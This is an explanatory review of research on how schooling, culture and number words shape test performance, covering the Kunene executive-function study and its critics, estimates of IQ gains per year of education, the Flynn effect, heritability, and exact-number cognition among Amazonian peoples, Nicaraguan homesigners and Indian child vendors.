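Backward span produced the largest gap between the Kunene groups. More than three-quarters of the unschooled children never reversed even two words, although the experimenters gave examples and repeated the instructions up to four times. The paper's wording is ambiguous and could be read as saying that only 22% of these children failed, but its statistics rule this out. It reports a chi-squared value of 147.6 for the differences between the four groups, which matches 14 of the 64 unschooled children passing. If 50 had passed, the value would be about 72.

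One table in the paper apparently has its row labels in the wrong order, because the figures match the paper's other results only if the labels move round by one place. As printed, the table seems to show the unschooled Kunene children doing better than the schooled ones. With the labels moved, the schooled children clearly outperformed their unschooled neighbours in card sorting and the hand game. They were ahead by only 0.14 of a word on forward span and 1.7 items on verbal fluency, and either difference could be due to chance.

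Going to school therefore can't by itself explain why the British children did so well on those two tests. Kroupin and his colleagues acknowledge that the fluency gap may largely reflect vocabulary, since British children may know the names of more animals. For forward span, they suggest a difference in method. People can hold about four items in mind unless they use a technique such as silently rehearsing the list. Of the 207 children outside Britain, only seven (3%) recalled more than four words, compared with 27 of the 76 British children (35%). Perhaps children pick up rehearsal only where people often ask them to memorize lists. Word length may also matter, because the groups spoke different languages and people remember fewer long words than short ones.

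### Other explanations for the gaps

The children may have understood the tests but found them strange. Cole and Gay (1972), in *Culture and Memory*, had already concluded that performance on memory tests depends on many features of the situation, and that researchers must vary these features before they can say how culture affects memory. Richland and Zhao describe rural and indigenous Latin American communities where children manage much of their own work and adults don't expect them to follow arbitrary rules. A child raised this way may see no point in re-sorting cards that are already in tidy piles. Doing the opposite of what an adult does, as in the hand game, might also seem silly or rude.

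The comprehension checks only partly resolve this worry. A child who sorts by colour has understood sorting, but may not have understood that the second instruction cancels the first. Forward span is better evidence that the children were trying, since all of them recalled at least some words. Kroupin and his colleagues also contrast backward span with syllogisms. One sentence about a distant planet changed how unschooled adults answered syllogisms, while four explanations with examples helped much less with backward span. That makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely, though the experimenters repeated the request rather than giving the children a practical reason to reverse a list.

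Hardship could explain part of the gap, since poor nutrition, severe stress and trauma can all delay mental development, and the comparisons adjusted only for age and sex. But it is a poor explanation for the whole gap, because it would mean that a third of the unschooled Kunene children over ten had less developed mental control than an ordinary British five-year-old. Kroupin and his colleagues point out that Kunene ten-year-olds look after livestock and younger siblings and collect food and firewood, jobs nobody would give a five-year-old in Nottingham. Hardship also doesn't always lower scores. Richland and Zhao cite a Bolivian study in which homeless children did better on a test of flexibility and planning than children with more stable homes.

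Genes are an even less likely explanation for the difference within Kunene. Twin studies in Western countries have found that scores on these tests are highly heritable, but high heritability within one population doesn't explain a gap between two. The two Kunene groups also came from the same closely related peoples, yet 91% of one group could reverse two words, compared with only 22% of the other. The study does less to rule out a genetic explanation for the gap between Kunene and Britain, whose children's lives also differed in almost every other way.

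Selection into school is the most serious of these problems. If parents send their most attentive children to school, or if richer families are more likely to enrol theirs, the schooled group would have scored higher even without lessons. Joseph Henrich, one of the study's authors, describes the region in the Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function* as "a kind of natural experiment", because some communities have schools and others don't. This helps, because children with no school nearby weren't kept at home for lack of promise. But schools were not placed at random, and communities that have one may also have more trade, money or contact with towns.

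The schooled Kunene children were also two years older on average, so the raw gap of 91% to 22% in backward span exaggerates the difference between children of the same age. But selection and age would need to have very large effects to explain a gap that size. Kroupin and his colleagues say their results are consistent with an effect of schooling but do not prove one. *School changes minds* (2026) reports that comparisons of same-age children in different grades find only a small effect of schooling on executive function, though those children were all in school already.

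### What the tests measure

Kroupin and colleagues accept that people everywhere need some form of mental control, and that other animals have it too. They argue that the standard tests measure both this control and skills that children learn in particular cultures. If so, psychologists would have to choose whether "executive function" means the universal ability or whatever the tests measure.

They illustrate the problem by imagining a Himba psychologist who considers cattle herding a basic test of the mind. A herder has to spend a full day watching the whole herd, its weaker and more troublesome animals, the landscape and any approaching danger. The psychologist finds that children in Boston do very badly at this, and so designs a herding video game, on which they do much better. The game is a fairer test for children who have no experience with livestock, but it still measures herding,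 for which they have little use. Similarly, a friendlier version of card sorting might raise the scores of Kunene children while still measuring a skill that matters mainly at school.

In April 2026, the journal that published the study ran two letters objecting to parts of this argument. In *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement*, Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues (2026) argue that tests designed in the West do not validly measure executive function elsewhere. On this view, the study mostly adds to the evidence that ill-suited tests fail to capture how children control their thinking, and shows little about executive function itself. Obradović and her colleagues had already applied this reasoning in an earlier study. They took a child's failure to switch rules as a sign that the child had not understood, and left card sorting out of their main analysis.

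Some of these critics prefer to ask adults who know a child how the child behaves in daily life. Obradović, Mazzaferro and others developed a free set of questions for this purpose, which they tested in seven countries and describe in *Executive Function from Observation and Reflection Tool (EFFORT)* (2026). With this method, children don't have to do a pointless task for a stranger. However, adults may judge children against local expectations, which makes it harder to compare a herder's child with a child in Nottingham.

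In the other letter, *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, Niebaum (2026) reanalysed the data to see whether the standard tests are still informative within each group. Older children generally did better than younger ones, including in the group that had never gone to school. Among the unschooled Kunene children, each extra year of age was associated with about 0.2 more words on backward span and 0.5 more correct responses in the hand game. Something other than schooling must have produced this improvement, whether biological growth, everyday responsibilities or both.

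Niebaum also compared the test scores with mathematics and reading scores, which were available for the Bolivian and schooled Kunene children. Of 18 comparisons, 17 showed a statistically significant positive relationship. The gesture-copying half of the hand game, which demands little self-control, showed no such relationship, so children who did well were probably not just more cooperative. Niebaum argues that if the tests mainly reflected exposure to school, the relationships should disappear after adjusting for years of schooling. Most became weaker, and all but one of the 18 stayed at or above zero, but only six remained statistically significant.

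There is some evidence that the tests measure more than time spent in school, but it is weak. Two children with the same number of years in school may have had very different teachers, or attended more or less often. The unschooled children had no mathematics or reading scores, so we also can't tell from the analysis whether children who are better at switching rules in a card game are better herders.

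In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) drop the choice they had posed and accept that executive function can be both universal and specific to a culture. They interpret Niebaum's correlations as a sign that card sorting and school mathematics draw on the same learned skill in handling arbitrary rules. This is plausible, but the correlations would look much the same if both drew on a general ability that children everywhere have to varying degrees.

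They concede less to Mazzaferro and colleagues. They agree that researchers should translate tests properly and use familiar examples, and say they did both. But they object to testing children only in ways that suit the children's existing habits. A Himba girl who herds goats today may enter a classroom next year, and her score on an unfamiliar, school-like task may then be useful. If children in some places are less willing to follow a stranger's arbitrary rules, that willingness may be part of what school teaches, and a test designed to avoid the issue would not measure it.

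This seems the better reading of the results, as long as we don't treat a low score as a measure of general mental control. A person's flexibility on one kind of task may be a poor guide to their flexibility on another. *Working Memory and Executive Functions* describes research by Ionescu and colleagues in which young adults from two countries took tests of flexibility in language, mathematics, perception and the use of rules. Few of the scores correlated, and those that did correlated weakly.

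Kroupin and his colleagues recommend isolating the universal part of executive function with tasks whose demands people face in every kind of society. They also cite a study of flexibility in which mostly unschooled Himba adults did better than schooled adults in the West. That study used less arbitrary choices than the standard tests.

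## What a year of school does to test scores

Simple comparisons of schooled and unschooled children, such as the one in Kunene, can't separate the effect of lessons from differences in who goes to school. Randomly keeping children out of school would be unethical, so researchers have looked for cases in which a law or a birthday gave similar people different amounts of schooling.

*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combines 28 studies with 615,812 participants and estimates that an extra year of education adds roughly 1 to 5 IQ points, depending on the research design. The paper counts any objective mental test as a measure of intelligence, whether it tests reasoning, memory, vocabulary or arithmetic, and converts each result to the IQ scale. That scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between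 85 and 115.

### Three ways to isolate the effect

Some studies test people at about age 12, before their education diverges, and again as adults. Researchers can then see whether, among people with similar early scores, those who stayed in education longer scored higher as adults. This removes much of able pupils' initial advantage, but not differences that the early test missed, such as ambition or a supportive family.

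Changes in the school-leaving age deal with these hidden differences better, because pupils don't choose when a law takes effect. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) describes a study that used this staggered change to compare more than 100,000 men's scores on the same kind of test, taken when they entered military service at 19. The estimated gain was 3.7 points for each extra year of school.

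A law like this affects only the pupils who would otherwise have left, so researchers have to scale up the average change across the whole age group to estimate the effect on those pupils. In 1972 Britain raised its leaving age from 15 to 16 for everyone born on or after 1 September 1957. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (2025) cites an estimate that 25% of pupils would have left a year earlier without the reform. Suppose average scores were half a point higher among people born just after that date than among people born just before it. Only a quarter of the group got an extra year because of the law, so their average gain would be 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 points. This calculation assumes that the reform affected scores only by lengthening schooling, and the result doesn't apply to pupils who would have stayed on anyway.

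Other studies use the birthday cut-off for starting school. A child born just before the cut-off may start a year ahead of a child born just after it, though they are almost the same age. Researchers plot scores against age within each of two adjacent school years, extend both lines to the cut-off date and measure the gap between them. In Israel, Cahan and Cohen did this with more than 12,000 pupils aged about 10 to 12. A year of school raised scores on all twelve tests, by about twice as much as a year of age. The method can go wrong if parents get bright children into school early or hold slower ones back. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob left out five studies that had not reported dealing with this.

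The table gives their estimate for each design. The ranges follow from the standard errors they report.

| Design | Participants | Mean age when tested | IQ points per extra year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test scores | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| School-leaving age | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 | 0.9 to 3.2 |
| Birthday cut-off | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.2 to 6.3 |

### Why the estimates differ

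The designs measure the effects of different years of education. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024), Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues point out that the cut-off studies cover starting school a year earlier, the leaving-age studies cover an extra year of basic education, and the earlier-score studies cover higher education. If early schooling raises test scores more than university does, that alone would make the estimates differ.

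The tests differ as well. In the cut-off studies, 38 of the 86 results came from tests of skills that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. A year of school added 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. The children were also still at school, and a pupil a year ahead may lose much of the lead when the class below covers the same material. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cut-off study that followed children into adulthood.

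It isn't clear how much the gains fade after people leave education. In studies that accounted for earlier test scores, the estimated benefit of a year of school fell from 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at 83. Studies of changes in the school-leaving age show no such decline.

The lowest estimate may still be too high. A score at age 10 is only a rough guide to ability at 18. Among children with the same score at 10, those who went on to university were probably somewhat more able by 18 than those who didn't, and the usual method counts this difference as an effect of university. Eriksson and his colleagues corrected for it in data on 6,766 British people born in the same week of 1970, who took a set of ability tests at 10 and a numeracy test at 34. The correction lowered the estimate from 0.87 to 0.42 points per year of higher education. A numeracy test is a questionable measure of adult intelligence,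 but the uncorrected figure was close to the average for studies of this kind, so the other estimates may be too high for the same reason.

The leaving-age figure of about 2 points is probably the best guide to the lasting effect of an extra year, at least for teenagers who would otherwise have left. The law decides who stays, and most of the tests took place long afterwards. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports a similar effect, equivalent to 2.4 points per year. It uses genetic variants linked to longer schooling, which people inherit more or less at random, though some of these variants may affect test scores by other routes. The paper also found an effect of about the same size in the other direction, from intelligence to years of schooling, which is why simple comparisons between people with more and less schooling are misleading.

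### Multiplying by ten

Ten years of school would add 12 points at the lowest of the three rates, 21 at the middle one and 52 at the highest. If schooled adults average 100, similar adults who had missed those ten years would average 88, 79 or 48. A score of 48 normally suggests a serious intellectual disability, which clearly doesn't fit the unschooled Liberian farmers who ran their own households. Either the calculation is wrong or the tests measure something much narrower than intelligence in people who have never been to school, and probably both.

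The sum is unreliable because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested whether the gains add up from one year to the next. Each further year may well add less. Eriksson and his colleagues found that people with two years of further education scored more than a point higher than a constant yearly gain would predict, which suggests that the first years produced most of the gain. The figure of 5.2 points is also for children of about 10, who may not keep the whole gain.

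Multiplying could also underestimate the total. The leaving-age studies mostly concern teenagers who had already spent years in class, and few of them had missed the year in which a child learns to read. An extra year at 15 may raise scores much less than that earlier year does.

### Countries where many adults had little schooling

Studies in poorer countries provide more evidence about those first years, but usually have to rely on weaker comparisons. Ellen Peters and her colleagues tested 181 adults in rural Ghana for *Explaining the Effect of Education on Health*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How schooling leads to good health*, the participants were mostly subsistence farmers from four villages and averaged a little over six years of school, while about half of all adults in rural Ghana had never been to school.

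In one question, participants saw two villages drawn as circles of stick figures, with people who had HIV in red. In one village, four of eight figures were red, and in the other, three of four. Participants had to judge the risk that a villager picked at random would be infected. The second village is riskier, but people who compare only the number of red figures choose the first. Participants with more schooling did better on numeracy, working memory, planning and switching attention. The researchers had no childhood scores, so they could not rule out that more able children had stayed in school longer.

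A study of adult brothers and sisters in Indonesia comes closer to showing cause, because siblings share parents and a home. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Sibling Study Finds Early Education Boosts Brain Power* reports that siblings with more schooling did better at quantitative and abstract reasoning decades later, and that the first nine years of school mattered most. The researchers also checked height, which school shouldn't affect. Better-educated people were taller in the sample as a whole, but not when compared with their own siblings, so childhood nutrition is an unlikely explanation for the reasoning gap. The height comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that parents kept their most promising child in school.

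*What determines adult cognitive skills?* (Behrman, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2014) found that schooling in Guatemala raised adults' verbal skills but not their nonverbal ones. Children who were taller for their age at six, a sign of better nutrition, had better nonverbal skills as adults, and years in skilled jobs improved both kinds. The finding that schooling didn't raise nonverbal skills is hard to reconcile with the Indonesian gains in abstract reasoning. The two studies used different tests and methods, and schools in the two countries may have taught different things.

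### The Flynn effect

Average scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the psychologist James Flynn. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) reports an average rise of three points per decade on full IQ tests. Scores rose by three to four points on tests of fluid intelligence, such as reasoning problems that need little outside knowledge, and by two points on tests of crystallized intelligence, such as vocabulary.

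Genes can't have changed fast enough to cause this. In *The cognitive impact of the education revolution* (2015), the sociologist David Baker and his colleagues argue that schools are one likely cause. Medical Xpress' *More schools, more challenging assignments add up to higher IQ scores* (2015) describes their evidence. Brain scans showed that typical school mathematics problems activate areas involved in fluid reasoning. In Peruvian farming communities, adults with more schooling did better on mental tests. The team also analysed more than 28,000 pages of textbooks from 1930 to 2000 to see how much they asked pupils to solve problems or find several ways to reach an answer. Baker says lessons moved from memorization towards this kind of work over the century.

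Longer schooling can't account for the whole rise. American adults gained about 25 points in 90 years. At 2.1 points per year of school, that would take 12 extra years for everybody, and their schooling didn't increase by that much. Even at 5.2 points, it would take almost five extra years. Baker's argument therefore depends heavily on lessons having become more demanding. The brain scans are weak support for that, because they show which areas pupils use for a problem, not whether years of practice improve those areas. The 2025 study of Britain's 1972 reform found that the extra year had no lasting effect on brain structure. Ritchie told Education Week (2018) only that schooling was plausibly "one mechanism" of the Flynn effect. Better nutrition and medical care are others.

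The rise has slowed since the 1980s, and in some places it has stopped or reversed. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* lists a standstill in Australia and declines in Norway, the United States and Austria. In Germany, *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* compared three groups totalling 19,474 secondary pupils and found that scores on reasoning with figures fell by about five points in a decade. We might expect scores to stop rising once nearly every child attends school and eats well, but a fall needs another explanation. The pandemic interrupted lessons for the most recent German pupils, but it can't explain declines found before 2020.

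### General ability or particular skills

By today's standards, the average American of 90 years ago would score about 75 on an IQ test. People have probably become much better at the kinds of problem on the tests without improving as much at everything else, since it is hard to believe that half the population was once close to intellectual disability.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this overlap with a statistic called the general factor, or *g*. If school improved whatever underlies *g*, scores should rise most on the tests most closely tied to *g*. If school instead improved particular skills, scores would rise on tests of those skills and hardly move on others.

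School clearly improves more than students' knowledge of the syllabus, since the cut-off studies found a gain of 3.8 points on tests of skills that schools don't directly teach. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* (2025) uses changes in the school-leaving age to conclude that education even makes people better at finding their way in a video game. This may not carry over to finding one's way through a forest. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite studies of small-scale societies in which children who go to school often develop weaker navigation skills, apparently because they make fewer trips away from home.

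Education could raise scores on many tests by improving separate skills rather than general intelligence (*g*). Ritchie, Bates and Deary studied people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took a range of tests at about 70. Their results best fit a model in which education improved some skills directly, without raising *g*. An earlier study by Ritchie and others linked education to higher IQ scores in later life but not to faster mental processing. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob leave open whether education raises *g*, because most of the studies in their 2018 meta-analysis looked at single tests and did not estimate it.

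The recent changes in scores also look more like changes in particular skills than in general ability. In Austria, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the link between different abilities weakened. Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig (2026), in *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations*, found that older Europeans' executive function improved between 2005 and 2022 independently of *g*. On balance, schooling seems to improve many skills at once, with little sign that it raises a single ability behind them all. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests this could happen because pupils learn strategies for remembering and reasoning, get used to taking tests, and spend years on work that demands more of working memory than most jobs would.

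### Uniform schooling and heritability

If schooling affects scores, a change in who gets it will change the heritability of scores, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that goes with differences in their genes. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna argue in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* that culture drives many changes in heritability because it keeps altering the conditions in which genes have their effects.

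Suppose that test scores in a country have a standard deviation of 15, so their variance is 225. Genes contribute 100 of this, unequal schooling 100 and everything else 25. Heritability is then 100 / 225, or 44%. If every child now gets the same schooling, the 100 from schooling disappears and heritability rises to 100 / 125, or 80%. Nobody's genes have changed, and the extra schooling may have raised the average score. Henrich and Muthukrishna claim more broadly that the heritability of whatever skills a society favours, including those measured by IQ tests, tends to rise over time.

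Identical twins who grew up apart offer a rough test, because the correlation between their scores is a common estimate of heritability. *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling* (Petrova, 2025) reports an analysis of 87 such pairs by Jared Horvath and Katie Fabricant. The correlation was 0.87 for the 52 pairs with similar schooling, 0.80 for the 25 pairs with somewhat different schooling, and 0.56 for the 10 pairs with very different schooling. Scores differed by an average of 5.8 points in the first group and 15.1 in the last, compared with about 17 for two unrelated people. Uchiyama and his colleagues would predict this pattern, but ten pairs is a very small sample, and twins with very different schooling probably had very different homes too.

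Behavioural geneticists have long understood this arithmetic and nobody disputes it, but researchers disagree about whether culture mostly works this way. Uchiyama and his colleagues themselves describe a case where culture does the opposite. In a sunny country, genes for skin colour strongly affect who gets skin cancer, but they matter less once people wear sunscreen, so heritability falls. Waring, Wood and Xue (2021), in *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation*, expect this lowering effect to dominate in the long run, as people adapt more through culture and less through genes.

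Schooling would act like sunscreen if it gave the most help to people whose genes put them at a disadvantage. *Education reduces dementia incidence and mitigates genetic risk* (2026) finds such an effect for dementia, using the British reform of 1972. There is little evidence of one for test scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob cite a single study in which schooling had an equalizing effect, while *Socioeconomic Differences in Cognitive Ability Across Childhood and Adolescence* (2026) concludes from earlier research that schooling neither narrows nor widens the gaps that come from family background or genes. If that is right, the sunscreen example fits schooling poorly, and equal access should raise heritability much as in the calculation above.

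Access to education is rarely equal at every level, though. A leaving-age law sets a minimum, and some pupils go on to university while others stop. If genes influence who goes on, a twin study will count part of the effect of those extra years as genetic, even though schooling produced it.

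## Counting without number words and arithmetic learned in markets

Counting is easier to study in isolation than schooling, which teaches so many things at once that it is hard to tell which of them raises a test score. A count list is a memorized, ordered series of number words or signs, such as "one, two, three". Adults in some societies have only a short list or none at all, so researchers can see how people handle quantities without this tool.

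### Number without counting

People can perceive number in at least two ways without a count list. *Cross-cultural differences in representations and routines for exact number* (Frank, 2012) describes a system that tracks up to three or four separate objects and a sense of the approximate size of larger sets. The newborns who could tell 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8 were probably using the approximate sense.

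These estimates follow Weber's law, so the typical error grows in proportion to the number. The standard deviation of a person's estimates for a set, divided by their average, stays constant. If that ratio were 0.15, the standard deviation would be 1.5 for estimates averaging 10 objects and 6 for estimates averaging 40. People who count don't lose accuracy in this way, so a constant ratio suggests that a person is estimating.

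The approximate sense of number seems to work much the same everywhere. The Mundurukú, an Amazonian people with few number words, judged which of two large sets of dots was larger about as well as French participants did. The evidence on small sets is mixed. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who learned a first language late had more trouble even with small sets. But deaf adults with no conventional language can report the number of items in sets of one to three perfectly, so a lack of language may delay this ability without preventing it.

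Children take much longer to learn exact larger numbers. An English-speaking child can take a year or more to go from understanding "one" to mastering the words up to "ten". According to MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers*, Tsimane children in Bolivia learn in the same order but start later. They grasp "one", then "two", "three" and "four", and then all the other number words they know.

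Psychologists explain this leap in two ways. Some think children match the first few number words to small sets, then notice that each next word in the list means one more object. If so, a child needs the list to form the idea of exactly seven. Others think people have such ideas innately and words only label them. In that case, adults with no word for seven should still understand that a set can have exactly seven members, though they might lack a reliable way to tell whether a particular set does.

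### The Pirahã and the Mundurukú

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon reported that the Pirahã of Brazil had words only for "one", "two" and "many". Frank and his colleagues later showed people a set of objects that grew from one to ten or shrank from ten to one, and asked how many there were. People used the word *hói* only for a single object when the set was growing, but for as many as six when it was shrinking. The word seems to mean something like "few", in which case the Pirahã have no word for any exact number.

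Gordon had also asked five Pirahã participants to match sets of objects. They made errors even when they only had to put one object beside each object in a row. Frank's team repeated the task with 14 people, after demonstrating it with small sets, and 13 of them made no errors. In harder versions, where people could not pair the objects, they estimated. One person used nine balloons to match a line of ten spools of thread.

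A person can pair seven objects with seven others without thinking of seven, by matching them one at a time until none are left. But the person must know that the match should be exact, so Frank concluded that the Pirahã he tested understood exact matching and lacked only a way to remember a particular large number. Everett and Madora later found errors on the pairing task in another village. They argued that Frank's participants had benefited from number lessons Madora had given in their village. Frank's team had found no sign that the participants knew any new number words, so it is unclear why the two villages differed.

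The Mundurukú have words for numbers up to about five, though they use "four" and "five" loosely. In one task, participants watched objects go into a container and some come out, then said how many were left. The answer was always zero, one or two, so the Mundurukú had the words to give it. French participants made almost no mistakes, while the Mundurukú made the kind of errors that come from estimating, apparently because they had lost track of the larger numbers.

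Amazonian villagers differ from French or American participants in far more than their number words, which weakens these comparisons. The Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words* points out that the Pirahã don't keep track of their ages or use money or units of measurement. They may do badly on these tasks because exact numbers have never mattered to them.

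### Tsimane adults who count to different heights

Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, reduced this problem by comparing adults within one society. The Tsimane language has words for numbers up to 100, but some adults know only the first few. The study included 15 "low counters", whose highest number was between 6 and 20, and 15 "high counters", who could count past 40.

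The researchers laid out a line of pebbles and asked each person to make another line with the same number. In the easy version, the lines were parallel, so people could pair the pebbles. In the hard version, the second line ran at right angles to the first, so people had to keep the number in mind. The test adapted to each person, as Young (2022) describes in *We’re only able to mentally represent an exact number*. High counters began with 10 pebbles, and low counters began with two fewer than their highest count. The next line had two more pebbles after a correct answer and one fewer after a mistake. The test ended after three failures at the same number, three correct matches of 20 or more, or 20 trials.

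The team then used a statistical model to estimate each person's switch point, the number above which their answers changed from exact to approximate. Suppose somebody matches 6, 8 and 9 pebbles correctly, but responds to 10 pebbles with 9 on one trial and 12 on another. That person's switch point would be about 9.

High counters got every parallel trial right, while low counters were right on only 70% of those with more than five pebbles. In the right-angled version, the average switch point was 28 for high counters and 7 for low counters. No low counter had a switch point above 11. All but one participant had a switch point at or below the highest number they could count to. Pitt and colleagues call this "unambiguous evidence" that language makes large exact number concepts possible.

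The evidence is good but not conclusive. Under the rules Young describes, someone who made no mistakes would finish at 24 pebbles, so the high counters' average of 28 must be partly an extrapolation. Everyone in that group could count well beyond the largest set, so only the results from the 15 low counters can show whether people can match more objects than they can count. Some of the low counters could count much higher than they could match. If they all lost track at about seven for some unrelated reason, most would still have a switch point below their highest count.

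The evidence would be more convincing if switch points rose in step with people's counts. MIT News describes such a pattern. Someone who can count to 10 starts making mistakes at eight or nine, and someone who can count to 15 starts at 13 or 14. The second example is hard to reconcile with Young's report that no low counter stayed exact beyond 11. Adults who can count further may also have had more schooling or more practice with money.

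An experiment with English speakers provides more direct causal evidence. Frank and his colleagues had them do the same matching tasks as the Pirahã while repeating a recorded text aloud, which kept them from counting in words. They could still pair objects with few errors, but on the hardest tasks they estimated, much as the Pirahã had. A memory task that used locations instead of words did not have this effect. People who learned to count in words therefore seem to need those words while they count. The experiment doesn't show whether someone who grew up with a different set of symbols could count without words.

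### Deaf adults who grew up around numbers

Unlike the Pirahã, Nicaraguan homesigners live among people who use exact numbers every day, but they have no conventional language. For *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four homesigners, aged 20 to 29, who had paid jobs. They did as well as hearing siblings and friends on a test of mentally rotating shapes.

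All four recognized coins and notes and could compare their values. Three did better than chance on every money task, which included judging whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note. They also held up fingers to show how many things they had seen. But when one retold a story about ten sheep in a pen, he held up nine fingers.

The researchers then showed them cards with pictures of objects and asked how many there were. The homesigners were always right for one, two and three. For larger sets they were usually close, but exactly right only 44% of the time with no time limit and 31% when they had only a second or two to look. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had also missed school scored 34% at a glance but did far better when they had time to count, so lack of schooling can't explain the homesigners' errors. Two deaf users of American Sign Language also did well, so deafness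 can't explain them either.

In another task, the experimenter put between 3 and 20 objects in a box and held up fingers to show the number. She then removed an object, doubled the number, stirred the contents, or did something else to them. The homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time when the number stayed the same and never when it changed. When it changed, they usually adjusted their answer in the right direction. They evidently understood that a set has an exact number and that taking one object away changes it. This is evidence against the idea that people need a count list even to think of large numbers as exact.

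The homesigners lacked a reliable way to find the number of items in a set. In six matching tasks, they were right on 93% of sets of up to three but only 33% of larger ones. The hearing and deaf comparison groups scored 91% and 94% on the larger sets. When the target was a row of disks in full view, the homesigners could have put one disk beside each, but they tried to keep track on their fingers and were right 61% of the time. When the experimenter knocked on their fists, none raised a finger for each knock, though that would have helped a lot.

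Four people is a very small sample, and the homesigners lacked much more than number words. Spaepen and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of language might matter, such as rules for combining words or stable symbols that reduce the load on memory. Flaherty and Senghas (2011), in *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, better isolated the effect of counting by testing 30 deaf and 10 hearing people on 11 tasks. The deaf participants used Nicaraguan Sign Language, a new language that deaf Nicaraguans had developed together, but some had learned to count as children, some as adults, and some not at all.

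Columbia University's *Numbers and Numerosity*, an account of the same project, reports that people without a count list could not accurately quantify things presented one after another. People who had learned to count as adults could, though they made more errors than those who had learned in childhood. The type of list didn't seem to matter much. Some people used older signs that showed six with six fingers and twenty with ten fingers twice, while others used newer one-handed signs that no longer showed one finger per object. The late learners' success suggests that adults who can't count are missing a tool they can still acquire. It doesn't prove that the list alone made the difference, because people weren't randomly assigned to learn it.

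### Fingers, knots and other substitutes

Counting doesn't have to use words. Edward Gibson, who co-wrote the Tsimane study, told MIT News that people could use their fingers "or something like that", if they had some independent way to represent the numbers. An abacus represents very large numbers by the positions of its beads. Even the Nicaraguan signers without a count list could sometimes find the exact size of a large set if they could see all of it.

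The best evidence against a special role for words comes from Australia. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes a study of Indigenous children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for large exact numbers. They did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Indigenous children relied on the positions of objects, a strategy the Melbourne children rarely used. People can use a spatial pattern to remember a number without a word for it, but only when the task provides a pattern, and someone who hears a series of knocks would have to invent one.

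People can also use number words and fingers together. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) describes the Awetý of Brazil, whose count list stops at 20. Their expression for ten means "our hands are complete", and their expression for twenty means "our feet are complete". Twelve speakers matched sets of up to 20 blocks with about 95% accuracy or better, using their hands first and looking at their feet for numbers above ten. When they heard knocks, with the quantities in random order, they set out the right number of blocks 87.5% of the time, compared with 93.2% for speakers of Brazilian Portuguese, a difference that could be due to chance. Some Awetý also use a knotted string to estimate how long a fishing trip will take.

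The study did not include sets above 20, so it doesn't show whether the Awetý lose exactness where their number words run out. Many of the participants also spoke other languages with number words, including Portuguese. But they used their fingers and toes to count, whereas the four homesigners did not use their fingers as a general tally. Exact counting seems to require an ordered set of symbols, which can be words, fingers or beads, and a routine for using them. The homesigners had fingers and a practical need for exact numbers, but these were not enough for them to invent the routine.

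People who already have a count list can adapt it more easily. The Oksapmin of Papua New Guinea count on 27 points of the body, from one hand up the arm, over the head and down to the other hand. Frank describes Geoffrey Saxe's research on how they added 8 and 6. People with little experience of money could count the first eight points but had no way to keep track of the next six. Those who had used money more found ways to do so, and the most experienced kept the second number on the other arm, which meant learning to start the list from either side.

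Trade may also help people learn to count. da Silva Sinha and colleagues cite research on the Tsimane in which no child aged three to eight could count fully without schooling, but more than half of adults could. The adults may have learned by buying and selling.

### Child vendors in Kolkata

Many children in Indian markets do arithmetic all day. A Brazilian study in the 1980s found that young street vendors were good at sums, but it included only five children. In *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,436 working children in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 pupils with no experience of selling.

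In Kolkata, researchers posed as shoppers and bought unusual quantities of two goods from each of 201 children. In one example, the shopper asks for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pays with a 200-rupee note. The child has to work out four things:

- potatoes: 0.8 × 20 = 16 rupees
- onions: 1.4 × 15 = 21 rupees
- total: 16 + 21 = 37 rupees
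- change: 200 − 37 = 163 rupees

Each child made three such sales, and a shopper who heard a wrong total asked the child to check it. By the second try, 95% of the children had the right total on the first sale, 97% on the second and 98% on the third. These figures are somewhat high because they include corrected answers. Most of the children did the sums in their heads.

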